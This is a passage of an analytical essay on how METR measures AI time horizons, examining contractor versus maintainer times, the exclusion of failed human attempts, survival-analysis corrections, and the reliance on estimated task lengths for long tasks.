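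Issue 11 shows how the argument works. On METR's own tasks, the models had horizons of about 9 minutes (GPT-4o), 29 minutes (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 39 minutes (o1). Putting these into METR's formula with a slope of 1 gives the following success rates:

| Model | Predicted from the maintainer's 5 minutes | Predicted from the contractor's 93 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 85% | 24% |
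| o1 | 89% | 30% |

If each model made ten of the 30 runs, the maintainer's time predicts about 24 successes and the contractor's time about six. None of the runs succeeded, so both predictions were too high, though the one based on the contractor's time was much closer.

We can't learn much about either kind of time from a single task, however many runs it has. Tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty for AI that the 30 runs on issue 11 are closer to one observation than to 30. Complete failure is unsurprising on a task well above a model's horizon and more surprising, though possible, on one well below it.

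The folder task suggests the opposite. The shortest of the four contractor times is 69 minutes, and for a task of that length the formula predicts a success rate of 36% for o1 and 12% for GPT-4o. Consistent success on any of the four tasks would therefore fit the maintainer's time better than the contractor's. METR's conclusion depends on the balance of results across a handful of tasks, and a few different issues could have changed it.

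The times also vary too little to show whether maintainer or contractor times are better for ranking tasks by difficulty. Three of the four maintainer times are identical, and the longest contractor time is only 1.6 times the shortest. The experiment can only test whether these issues were about as hard for AI as other tasks of 5 to 20 minutes or as other tasks of one to two hours.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty changes little with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes even that comparison less sharp than METR's formula implies. On issue 1, the contractor's 81 minutes is 16 times the maintainer's 5, but only the increase from 30 to 81 minutes, a factor of 2.7, makes much difference to the expected difficulty. The two predictions are closer together than those in the table, so it takes more tasks to tell which is right.

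METR's scoring of the issues may also have worked against the models, because people judged whether the code was good enough to merge, which is often a stricter standard than the automatic scoring on the main suite. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected many AI-written solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. The tests rarely rejected valid solutions. In a small check of 27 issues, maintainers found only one such case.

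If stricter marking lowered the models' scores on the internal issues, those scores would have been lower than predicted from maintainer time even if maintainer time were the right measure of difficulty. The contractors had to meet the same strict standard, so their times already include some of the work it required. This may partly explain why their times fitted the models' scores better.

A simpler reason to expect contractor time to fit is that METR built its scale from contractors' times, so a new task timed in the same way is already on that scale. A maintainer's time is a different kind of measurement and isn't directly comparable with times for the rest of the suite. The finding suggests that anyone adding tasks to METR's suite should use contractors' times, but it doesn't show that a scale built entirely from maintainers' times would predict AI success any worse.

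All three models date from 2024, and the experiment could not simply be repeated with current models. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, such as Claude Opus 4.6, the formula predicts a 99% success rate on issue 11 using the maintainer's time and 89% using the contractor's. Distinguishing between those two rates would take far more tasks. A new test would need issues that take maintainers several hours, and contractors willing to spend a day or more on each.

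### People and models lacked different things

Kwa and colleagues observed that contractors and AI agents found different things hard, so contractor time is not a good guide to how difficult a task is for AI. The contractors lacked knowledge of tools and techniques that the models consistently had. The models appeared to struggle instead with the wider context that work in a real codebase requires.

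A model needs no explanation of DVC, so a task that is slow for people only because it uses DVC should be easier for AI than the contractor's time suggests. A task that depends on how ten files fit together may be harder than the time suggests. If a set of issues contains both kinds, the errors can cancel, making contractor time look accurate on average even though it is wrong for individual tasks.

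METR tested something close to this with an ordinary task from its suite, in which the worker searches a collection of folders for one fact in a research report. The original question names the report. In a second version, METR replaced the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless ones such as "my_file", and told the worker only that the answer was in one of the files. Someone who knows a project knows where things are kept, and this version removed most of the clues that help an outsider find them.

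The contractors' time rose from 24 to 53 minutes. Given those times, METR's formula would predict a fall in o1's success rate from about 62% to 43%, but it rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed an answer. Without a name to search for, it looked through the files more broadly and found the report more often. METR made only about a hundred runs across the two versions, so the rise could be chance, but there was no sign of the predicted fall.

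Kwa and colleagues found a related weakness when they reviewed failed runs from the main suite. In 16 of 32 failures, o1 abandoned the task too early, often submitting an answer before looking at all the relevant code or information. In another task, agents were told that a document in the working folder explained how to use a programming interface, but they typically guessed at the commands first and opened the document only after an error. Even an expert programmer who worked this way would do badly in an unfamiliar codebase.

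### Is the gap an onboarding cost?

The most natural explanation for the maintainers' speed is that they already knew the codebase, while the contractors had to learn some of it during the task. If so, most of the gap is onboarding time, which the maintainers had spent earlier and could spread over all their later work.

Full onboarding takes much longer than 80 minutes. The contractors learned only what one issue required. Kwa and colleagues write that onboarding can last from a few weeks to more than a year, and that new employees often start to produce economic value midway through. They put that point at around one month, or 167 working hours.

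A newcomer who spent a full working month learning the codebase and then saved 80 minutes on every issue would make up the time after roughly 125 issues. The actual number would be lower, because new employees do some useful work while they learn and probably save more than 80 minutes on longer jobs. But for a single small job, having an outsider spend an hour and a half takes less time than training a maintainer. A maintainer can finish in five minutes only after spending far longer learning the codebase, and the five minutes don't include that time.

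The times METR recorded for grading fit this explanation. Contractors took an average of 8 minutes to grade a solution and maintainers took 3.5, a ratio of only 2.3. Someone who grades many solutions to the same issue has to learn the relevant code only once, so learning it adds less time per solution than it does for someone who solves one issue and leaves. But the contractors' grades were much less consistent, so some contractors may have saved time by not understanding the code very well.

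Other explanations could account for part of the gap. METR's staff may be faster at this kind of work because METR hired them for it and they do it every day. The maintainer who takes on an issue may also be the one who already knows the answer, perhaps because they found the fault. The recorded five minutes would then cover only the repair, while the contractor's time also includes the diagnosis.

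Timing the same contractor on more issues in the repository would help show whether the gap comes from learning the codebase or from skill. If it comes from learning the codebase, the extra 80 minutes should shrink quickly, and by the tenth small issue the contractor should be nearly as fast as a maintainer. If it comes from skill, most of the gap should remain. METR could also time its maintainers on a codebase they have never seen. If they still finished several times faster than the contractors, familiarity with METR's code could not be the main reason for their speed.

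Why maintainers are faster also affects what to expect from AI agents. Agents in METR's experiment started every run without the old discussions, plans, emails and records of earlier work that had informed the maintainers. If the maintainers' advantage is mainly information, agents given the same information could gain much of that advantage within minutes, because a model can read much faster than a person. Their success on real issues would then improve without any change to the models.

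That argument assumes that agents would make good use of what they receive. The 2024 models often failed to look for information they already had access to, and more documents would have been of little help to an agent that didn't open them. Some of what maintainers know may not be written down. A direct test would be to run agents with and without the project's records, then compare the improvement with the roughly 80 minutes that familiarity saved a person.

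Maintainer time also helps determine whether an AI agent is worth using. Kwa and colleagues point out that using an agent on real work is only worthwhile if it costs less than having a maintainer do the job, including the cost of the time someone spends reviewing the agent's code. At an average of 3.5 minutes per review, a maintainer who has to read two solutions before finding a good one spends seven minutes reviewing. Small issues take less time to review than this average, but on a job that takes a maintainer five minutes, an agent can save very little time.

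## What happens when failed attempts are left out?

METR's contractors succeeded in roughly 60% of their attempts at HCAST tasks, and the hours they spent on failed attempts don't count towards any task's length. If six people each finish a task in an hour, METR rates it at one hour. If two people finish another task in an hour and four others give up, METR still rates it at one hour, although this task is probably harder than the first.

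### Why METR averages only the successes

A fuller measurement would plot, for each task, the share of qualified people who have finished after one hour, two hours and so on. Kwa and colleagues judged it too difficult to collect enough attempts for this. Estimating the share who finish by a given time to within ten percentage points takes about 100 attempts. For an eight-hour task at $50 to $100 an hour, that could cost $40,000 to $80,000 before bonuses. With METR's usual four attempts, the margin of error is close to 50 points.

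Kwa and colleagues also wanted to exclude failures whose causes don't apply to AI models. A substantial fraction of the human failures seemed to be of this kind. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme, which METR had designed to get as many successes as possible, also rewarded quick guesses and giving up early.

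People completed every task at least once, so a failure doesn't mean the task was impossible. But many of these successes came from METR's own staff or from people working under different conditions, and METR didn't use those times as baselines.

Leaving out the people who failed on HCAST lowers AI results. RE-Bench instead keeps poor attempts in the average that sets the pass mark, which makes it easier for AI systems to pass.

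### How the omission shortens long tasks

People who finish a task within the time available tend to be the faster ones, so leaving out the others makes the task look shorter than it would if everyone had worked to the end. This lowers the measured AI horizons. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. The baseliners failed often enough that their own 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an analysis of METR's human data, estimates the baseliners' success rate on 16-hour tasks at about 22%, based on a curve fitted to the human attempts.

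A simple calculation shows how the bias grows with task length. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR put the spread of individual baseline times at 0.78 on the scale of natural logarithms, or a factor of about 2.2. If times are log-normal with this spread, everyone stops after eight hours and nobody fails for any other reason, the results are as follows:

| Time within which half of all people would finish | Share who finish within 8 hours | Geometric mean of their times |
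|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3 hours 5 minutes |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4 hours 18 minutes |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5 hours 13 minutes |
| 32 hours | 4% | 5 hours 52 minutes |

Leaving out failed attempts shortens the two-hour task by only a few minutes, but it shortens the 32-hour task by more than four fifths. The longest task takes 16 times as long as the shortest, but only about three times as long when only successful attempts are counted. An AI system that advanced from the shortest of these tasks to the longest would therefore appear to have progressed much less than it had. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues say they may be underestimating how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is.

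METR's actual ratings are probably not compressed this much. Most of its ratings above eight hours are estimates, and many people failed for reasons unrelated to a time limit. However, METR calculated the spread of 0.78 from successful attempts, and the spread among everyone who tried is probably wider, which would increase the bias.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* adds that different engineers seem to have succeeded on different tasks. If so, each task's length reflects whoever did best on it, and perhaps no single baseliner could match these lengths across the whole suite. For example, a contractor who is quick at cryptography may set the length of one task but fail a machine learning task whose length comes from someone else.

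Lucky guesses can shorten measured task lengths further, because METR discards wrong guesses but keeps right ones, with their very short times. If two people each work out an answer in an hour, the task length is 60 minutes. If a third person then guesses correctly after five minutes, the geometric mean falls to 26 minutes. Kwa and colleagues mention that the bias may be especially strong when guessing is involved, since guessing can make both people and models fail. Two of their tasks, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", ask the worker to identify a hidden function while limiting how often they test it. These were among the hardest tasks for AI models relative to their length, possibly because many people failed them too and the length ratings left out those failures.

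Random error in the human times has the opposite effect on the longest tasks. A task with one or two successful attempts may have a long rating partly because those people happened to be slow. METR's March note concludes that the ratings of most of its longest tasks are therefore probably overestimates. Both effects can occur in the same suite, since leaving out failures shortens the ratings of long tasks in general, while some of the very longest ratings are likely to be that long because a worker was slow.

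### Counting unfinished attempts

Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, after 2 and 4.5 hours, and the other two stop after eight hours without finishing. METR's method would use only the two successful times, which have a geometric mean of 3 hours. It would leave out the eight hours that each of the other two people worked.

Survival analysis can include failed attempts. Medical researchers use this set of statistical methods to study how long patients live. Some patients are still alive when a study ends, so the researchers know only that these patients live longer than the time observed. Similarly, if a person stops work on a task after eight hours without finishing, we know only that the task would take them more than eight hours.

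The simplest version assumes that a person's chance of finishing in the next hour stays the same however long they have already worked. If r is the rate of finishing per hour, the probability of still being at work after t hours is e^(−rt), and the probability density of finishing at exactly t hours is r·e^(−rt). Multiplying the terms for the four attempts gives the likelihood of the data:

L(r) = r·e^(−2r) × r·e^(−4.5r) × e^(−8r) × e^(−8r) = r²·e^(−22.5r)

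The likelihood is highest when r = 2/22.5, or about 0.089 per hour. The estimated mean time to finish is 1/r:

22.5 / 2 = 11.25 hours

This is the total hours all four people worked, divided by the number of successes. An unfinished attempt adds hours to the total but no success.

METR's 3 hours is best compared with a median, because the geometric mean estimates the median. When the chance of finishing is constant, the median is about 0.69 times the mean, or 7.8 hours here. The time based only on successful attempts is then too short by a factor of 2.6.

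A constant chance of finishing isn't realistic for most work, since nobody completes a four-hour programming task in the first minute. A log-normal distribution with METR's spread of 0.78 almost rules out such early finishes. It gives a median of about 6.5 hours for the same four attempts, which is still more than twice METR's figure.

The constant-chance method can also underestimate the mean when some people are much faster than others. Suppose half of the pool takes 3 hours on average and the other half takes 20, and that each person's chance of finishing is constant. The fast people finish first, so those still working after eight hours are mostly slow, and the group's finishing rate falls from about 0.19 per hour at the start to 0.08. If everyone stops at eight hours, dividing total hours by successes gives about 7.4 hours in a large group, while the true mean is 11.5. *Within-task hazards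 of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a related result for AI failures, which is that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce a rate that seems to fall as tasks get longer.

### Do irrelevant failures justify leaving the time out?

In METR's January note on the limits of the metric, Thomas Kwa accepts that survival analysis would increase the measured task lengths. He defends leaving out failed attempts on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, counting failed attempts raises AI horizons by 28–47%.

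The time someone worked before stopping is still informative when they stopped for a reason unrelated to the task. Someone called away by a family emergency after three hours has still shown that they needed more than three hours to finish. Dropping such attempts lowers the estimated task length even if everyone is interrupted at the same hourly rate, because slower workers are more likely to be interrupted before they finish.

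For example, a task might take eight hours on average, with a constant chance of finishing at any moment. If interruptions end attempts at the same rate, half of the people finish, and those who do take four hours on average. METR's method would halve the measured length of the task. Dividing all the hours worked by the number of successes gives the correct eight hours. Random interruptions are the easiest failures for survival analysis to handle, because it assumes that a person's reason for stopping is unrelated to how close they were to finishing.

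People who stop because they expect a task to take too long are harder to handle. METR's pay encouraged this, since a contractor could look at a task for 20 minutes, decide that it would take days and choose another. Survival analysis would count this as 20 minutes of work without a success, which greatly understates what the contractor had learned about the task's length. The opposite can also happen, if a capable person gets bored and quits shortly before finishing. Kwa and colleagues saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities, and say it is unclear how this affects the remaining times.

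METR's practical objection applies most strongly to estimating a separate curve for every task. With four attempts per task, an analyst can instead assume that the curve has the same shape for all tasks and estimate only its position for each one. In its March note, METR already uses one shared spread to measure the error in its baselines. It also lists accounting for failed baselines among the reasonable changes it didn't make because they would have required a different kind of model.

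### Wrong answers submitted early

Survival analysis gives odd results when people submit a wrong answer instead of running out of time. In the four-person example, suppose one of the people who worked for eight hours had instead submitted a wrong answer after 30 minutes. Total working time would fall from 22.5 hours to 15, and the estimated mean would fall by a third, from 11.25 hours to 7.5, even though that person did no better at the task. If both had submitted wrong answers after 30 minutes, the estimate would be 3.75 hours, close to the 3.25 hours obtained by leaving them out.

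The calculation treats someone who submits a wrong answer after 30 minutes as if they had the same chance of finishing in the next hour as everyone still working. But this person believed they had already finished. Whether they would have reached the right answer depends on whether they would have checked their work or been told about the mistake. HCAST tasks penalize few single mistakes, but submitting too early is one of them. On SWAA's fill-in-the-blank questions, by contrast, people could keep trying until they answered correctly or chose to skip the question.

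A wrong answer is better evidence about how reliably people can do a task than about how long it takes. If half of skilled workers give a wrong answer to a 10-minute task, calling it a 20-minute task would be misleading, because another 10 minutes might not help them. Reporting the human success rate alongside the length would be clearer. An analyst who wants a single number has to decide how many minutes to add for each error, which the timing data can't determine.

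### Simpler corrections and the choice of average

Benchmarks sometimes report only the success rate and the average time of the successes. Dividing one by the other gives a rough correction:

corrected time = t̄ / s

Here t̄ is the mean time of the successful attempts and s is the share of attempts that succeeded. A ten-minute task with a 95% success rate becomes a 10.5-minute task, while an eight-hour task with a 40% success rate becomes a 20-hour one. If failed attempts last as long on average as successful ones, the formula gives the same answer as dividing total hours by the number of successes. It overcorrects if most failures were quick guesses and undercorrects if people failed only after a full day's work.

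*Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (2026), a robotics paper, uses a milder penalty. It counts each failed run as twice the mean successful time, t̄, so with a success rate of s, the average over all runs is (2 − s)·t̄. That average can never exceed twice the successful-only mean, however rarely anyone succeeds. In the four-person example, this method would count each eight-hour failure as 6.5 hours, less than the person worked. Such a penalty can help rank robots on the same task, but it doesn't estimate how long a person would need.

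The methods give very different lengths for the same four attempts:

| Method | Task length |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successes (METR's method) | 3 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of the successes | 3.25 hours |
| Each failure counted as twice the mean success | 4.9 hours |
| Mean success divided by the success rate | 6.5 hours |
| Survival analysis, log-normal times (median) | 6.5 hours |
| Survival analysis, constant chance (median) | 7.8 hours |
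| Survival analysis, constant chance (mean) | 11.25 hours |

Whether failures count matters much more here than the choice between a geometric and an arithmetic mean, though Kwa puts the difference between the two means at about 25% across METR's suite. The geometric mean better shows how long a typical successful worker takes. The arithmetic mean is more useful for a budget, because a company that hires people by the hour for many jobs pays for the slow ones in full.

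That company also has to pay the people who fail, and neither average of the successes includes their hours. Dividing total hours by the number of successes counts those hours, whatever the reason for each failure. In the example, the company would pay for 11.25 hours of work per finished task, provided it could recognise a correct result. The figure depends on how long the company lets people try. With a five-hour limit, the same four people would work 16.5 hours for two successes, or 8.25 hours per success.

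### Which failures are evidence of difficulty?

If a qualified person was still working when time ran out, the attempt should count, because it is clear evidence that the task is long. Attempts that ended because the person was interrupted, lost interest or moved to a better-paid task should usually count too, with the hours worked recorded as unfinished work. These attempts are weaker evidence of the task's length, and including them won't fully correct the estimate when people left because they expected to need much longer.

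The case for leaving out failures is strongest when a person lacked the necessary expertise. If the aim is to measure how long a competent specialist takes, a failure by someone from another field is weak evidence. But the same rule should then apply to successes, and METR keeps the times of poorly matched contractors who eventually finish. Dropping such people only when they fail is inconsistent. It would be safer to decide who is qualified before anyone sees the result, because it is tempting to judge people unsuitable after they fail.

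METR's recordings of its baseliners could help reviewers work out why each attempt ended. They could separate people who ran out of time from people who left early or gave a wrong answer, then calculate task lengths using several ways of treating these failures. If a task's length barely changed, the reasons for failure wouldn't matter much. The lengths of the shortest tasks are likely to change little, since METR's staff rarely failed on SWAA.

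AI models don't fail for all the reasons people do, such as leaving for better-paid work, but they do sometimes give up early. Kwa and colleagues attributed 8 of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4, and half of the failed o1 runs they reviewed, to abandoning the task too early. METR counts these runs as AI failures but excludes people who give up when it calculates task length. If long tasks are hard partly because they make people give up, excluding those people removes part of the difficulty from the human side of the comparison.

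When everyone fails, even survival analysis can't give a finite estimate of the task's length without further assumptions. The failed attempts then show only that the task is probably long. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 have no valid measured time, partly because there were too few successes. For those tasks, METR relies on someone's judgement of how long the work should take.

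## What happens when nobody is timed and the length is estimated?

Timing people on a long task is expensive mainly because most of them fail. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* puts the baseliners' success rate on 16-hour tasks at about 22%, so METR would need about 18 attempts to get four successes. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, a single task takes 288 hours of paid work. At $50 to $100 an hour, that costs $14,400 to $28,800 before bonuses.

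METR's January 2026 suite, TH1.1, has 26 tasks of eight hours or more without a measured time. If they take 16 hours on average, timing them all to this standard would require about 7,500 hours of work, three times as much as METR recorded for its entire first suite, and cost roughly $370,000 to $750,000. The work would also have to be quick, because by May, four months after METR released the suite, the best models had exceeded what it could measure. A slow timing effort could produce accurate lengths for tasks that are too easy to tell the latest models apart.

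An expert's estimate costs very little by comparison, and METR has come to depend on estimates for most of its long tasks.

### How many of METR's task lengths are estimates?

| | TH1 (March 2025) | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the suite | 170 | 228 |
| Share of all tasks with an estimated length | 12% | 29% |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with a measured time | 6 | 5 |
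| Long tasks without one | 8 | 26 |

The 12% comes from Kwa and colleagues, who used researchers' estimates for 21 of the 169 tasks they counted. The 29%, or about 66 tasks, comes from Nguyen and Fithian. The numbers of long tasks come from METR's announcement of the new suite.

From the first suite to the second, the number of long tasks more than doubled, but the number with measured times fell by one. Both totals presumably include RE-Bench's seven tasks, whose length METR set at eight hours by design, so even fewer long tasks may have lengths based on ordinary timed attempts.

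METR also estimates the lengths of many shorter tasks. If Nguyen and Fithian define an estimated task as METR does, about 40 of the 66 estimated tasks they count are rated below eight hours. Those 40 are only about a fifth of the 197 tasks below eight hours, while more than four fifths of the tasks of eight hours or more have estimated lengths.

METR added long tasks partly to measure the strongest models more precisely. The upper confidence limit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. Adding long tasks narrows the interval whether or not METR has timed anyone on them, so a narrower interval doesn't mean that METR knows the human times any better.

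For TH1.1, METR revised its estimates of how long humans take on 26 of the 155 tasks it kept from the first suite, or a sixth of them. It had also rewritten the instructions or corrected the scoring for half of the 26, and such changes can affect how long the work takes.

### What the estimates are based on

When METR has no reliable completion times for a task, it uses either an expert's estimate or the time from a quality-assurance test. In such a test, someone works through the task to check that the instructions make sense and that the scoring program accepts a correct answer. This gives a real working time, but a tester who already knows the intended solution may finish much faster than a contractor would, and one who stops to report faults may take longer.

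An expert who estimates a task's length has to imagine a particular person doing it. METR wants the time of a skilled person who is new to the project. A researcher who helped write the task knows which approaches fail, and can easily forget the hours a newcomer would spend finding that out. On METR's own code, people who knew the project finished small jobs 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors, so the estimate depends heavily on whom the expert imagines.

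Even an accurate estimate may not be comparable with METR's measured times, because METR averages only successful attempts. If half of all qualified people would finish a task within an eight-hour limit, METR could rate it at about 4 hours 18 minutes, while an expert who correctly judged how long the typical person needs would say eight hours.

A suite that measures times for medium tasks and estimates them for long ones could therefore make the long tasks look almost twice as long as they should relative to the medium ones. As AI systems improved from medium tasks to long ones, their horizons would rise by almost one doubling more than their real progress justified. The actual effect is probably smaller, because many contractors failed for reasons other than running out of time, and some experts may underestimate long tasks.

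Random errors in the estimates matter less. ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results to account for uncertainty in the human times, including the estimated ones. The confidence intervals around AI horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But this doesn't rule out an error that the same few researchers make on every long task, and adding more tasks would not average that error out.

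In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, Cotra (2026) doesn't take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally, partly because long tasks more often have "guesstimated" human times. The model's 95% confidence interval already runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In its original paper, METR calculated such intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and AI runs. This captures some of the random error in the task lengths, but not an error common to all the long tasks.

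Among the long tasks, AI difficulty rises steadily with estimated length, which is some evidence that the estimates are informative. However, a researcher who has watched AI models fail at a task may give it a longer estimate. Estimated length and AI difficulty would then rise together even if the estimates poorly predicted how long people take. METR could avoid this problem by recording every estimate before any model attempts the task.

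### Six issues from SWE-bench Verified

The best way to check an estimate is to time people on the same task, as Kwa and colleagues did with contractors on six issues from SWE-bench Verified.

The benchmark's annotators had placed each issue in a time range, such as "under 15 minutes" or "one to four hours". To calculate horizons, Kwa and colleagues gave all the issues in a range the same length.

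| Annotators' range | Issues timed | Length assigned | Contractors' times | Contractors' average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 4 | 3.9 min | 8, 26, 67 and 84 min | 32.9 min | 8.4 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 2 | 120 min | – | 131.6 min | 1.1 |

The contractors took about eight times the assigned length on the easy issues, but close to the assigned length on the harder ones.

Part of the gap comes from reducing each range to a single number. Each assigned length is the geometric mean of the range's two ends, √(60 × 240) = 120 minutes for the harder issues and √(1 × 15) ≈ 3.9 minutes for the easy ones. "Under 15 minutes" has no natural lower end, and the 3.9 minutes comes from setting it at one minute. With a lower end of five minutes, the assigned length would be 8.7 minutes and the ratio would fall from 8.4 to 3.8. No choice within the range would close the gap, because the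 contractors' average is more than twice the upper limit of 15 minutes.

The annotators may still have judged well, because they were asked about someone who knew the code, while the contractors had to learn it as they worked. If that learning added 29 minutes to every issue, the easy ones would have taken 32.9 minutes and the harder ones about 149, fairly close to the 131.6 minutes the contractors needed. If it instead multiplied every time by 8.4, the harder issues would have taken almost 17 hours.

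The size of the gap is very uncertain, since the slowest of the four contractor times is more than ten times the fastest. If the four issues were a random sample of the easy ones, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.5 to 46. Easy issues probably take contractors longer than 3.9 minutes, but the true ratio could well be 3 or 20.

Timing one attempt at each of another 20 easy issues, at about half an hour per attempt, would take around 11 hours and cost $550 to $1,100 before bonuses. If the new times varied as much as the first four, the average would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. The cost of timing people is therefore a poor reason to estimate the length of half-hour tasks, though it is a good reason to estimate week-long ones.

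### How underestimating easy tasks speeds up apparent progress

Kwa and colleagues found that AI horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that SWE-bench Verified's time annotations may explain the difference, because the annotations may underestimate contractor time more on easy issues than on hard ones.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a weak model solves exactly half of the easy issues, and a model released a year later solves exactly half of those in the one-to-four-hour range. Each model's horizon is then the length assigned to the issues it solves half the time:

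| Lengths used | Weak model's horizon | Strong model's horizon | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the annotators' ranges | 3.9 min | 120 min | 31-fold | 74 days |
| From the contractors' attempts | 32.9 min | 131.6 min | 4-fold | 183 days |

Both rows use the same AI results. Using the shorter lengths for easy issues lowers the weak model's horizon by a factor of more than eight but hardly changes the strong model's, so the same progress appears more than twice as fast.

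The individual models follow this pattern. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, has a horizon of about six minutes on METR's tasks, 7.8 times its horizon on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o1, from later that year, has a horizon of about 39 minutes on METR's tasks and about 49 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, a ratio of 0.8.

On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3 Opus has a horizon of less than a minute, although the easiest issues have an assigned length of 3.9 minutes. The fitted curve reaches a 50% success rate only at a length shorter than any task in the benchmark. A horizon like this depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve as well as on the annotations.

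Between these two models, the ratio changes almost tenfold. The annotation error differs by a factor of about 7.7 between easy and hard issues, which is enough to explain most of the change, though the estimate is rough. Other causes could have contributed. SWE-bench Verified consists of public code, so later models may have seen some of the solutions during training. It is also an industry standard, so developers have a reason to improve their models on this kind of issue in particular. Kwa and colleagues used reported scores for this comparison, and the set-ups behind those scores may have improved over the year.

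If the annotations are wrong, corrected lengths would bring the doubling time closer to METR's 143 days. If developers instead specialised in this kind of work, models really did improve faster on it than on METR's tasks, and more accurate human times would not remove the difference.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of METR's 20 November update that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the additions as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work.

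Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the expanded suite are estimates. Citing the technology news outlet The Information, he writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is in line with METR's January results of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The level, a working week of 40 hours, is new. It is well above the 16 hours at which METR considered measurements on the previous suite unreliable, and five times as long as METR used to pay a contractor to work on one task.

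Four successful attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $8,000 to $16,000 before bonuses, even if nobody failed. If only one attempt in five succeeded and the failures took as long, the cost would be $40,000 to $80,000. Each person would also have to be free for a week, and people with the skills for this work usually have jobs.

Errors in the estimates affect the doubling time only if they are proportionally different for short and long tasks. Suppose the best horizon rises from 12 to 40 hours in a little over six months, a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the tasks rated at 40 hours actually take a typical contractor 24, and the rating of 12-hour tasks is correct, the horizon has doubled only once, and the doubling time is more than six months. If the tasks rated at 40 hours take 67, the doubling time is about two and a half months.

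An error of this size is plausible because both alternatives differ from 40 hours by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than the typical spread of about 2.3 between successful workers on the same task. An estimator who understood the task could be wrong by this much just by picturing a somewhat faster or slower worker than METR intends.

On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates were close to the contractors' times for the two harder issues, which is mildly reassuring about long tasks. But those two issues took a little over two hours on average, and an estimator can get more wrong on a longer project. During a 40-hour project, a person may abandon an approach and start again, or find a shortcut the estimator never thought of.

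For some of the new tasks, METR judges the quality of the result against human standards and relies less on human time. In one task, models design AI evaluations, which METR's researchers score. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, and that every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier. In another task, models grade philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

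METR can find that an evaluation produced by a model isn't worth using without timing anyone, but it needs to know how long the task takes a human to say whether the model failed at a two-day task or a two-month one. That time is hard to estimate for open-ended work, since one researcher might have a good idea for an evaluation in an afternoon and another might not have one in a month. The work also has no natural end point, so its length depends on how good the result has to be.

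### Asking language models how long people take

A language model can estimate human times for thousands of tasks at almost no cost. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses such estimates for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. Language models estimated how long a person would need to reach each of several score thresholds on each problem. Based on these estimates, AI time horizons double roughly every five months.

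The post compares this with METR's doubling time of about seven months, which covers 2019 to 2025, while the WeirdML data run from June 2023 to February 2026. For models released since 2023, METR found doubling times of 165 days (about 5.4 months) on its first suite and 131 days (about 4.3 months) on TH1.1. The growth rate based on model-estimated times is therefore closer to METR's measurements than the seven-month figure suggests.

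The models' estimates agree less well with a person's judgement of the task lengths themselves. The post's author also estimated the human times for three tasks and used those estimates to correct the models'. The correction made AI horizons about three to eight times shorter and lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months (interval 4.4 to 6.8). The corrected horizons are close to METR's, but the author thinks this is probably a coincidence.

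The author thinks the models overestimate mainly at the highest thresholds. Someone with weeks or months can find ways around a problem, such as simulating more data, working out how the original data were generated or labelling examples by hand. An estimate that assumes a person spends two months improving the same program would miss these possibilities. The author is less sure that the models overestimate at the easier thresholds.

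The assigned lengths on SWE-bench Verified were too short for easy tasks, while the estimated lengths here may be too long for hard ones. Both errors widen the range of task lengths, which makes AI progress look faster than it would with contractors' times. If the hard tasks were overestimated, we would expect the correction to lengthen the doubling time, as it did. But the correction is based on one person's estimates for three tasks and could itself be well off. Nobody was timed on the tasks at any stage, so the comparison shows how much two kinds of estimate differ but not which is more accurate.

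### Inferring human time from AI performance

*BRIDGE* (2026) goes further and predicts human times without asking anyone, person or model, to estimate them. The method starts with AI systems' results on a set of tasks. It uses item response theory to give each task a difficulty rating, so a task that only the strongest systems solve is rated as harder than one that most systems solve. On benchmarks with human times, this difficulty rises approximately in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need:

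θ = a + b · log t

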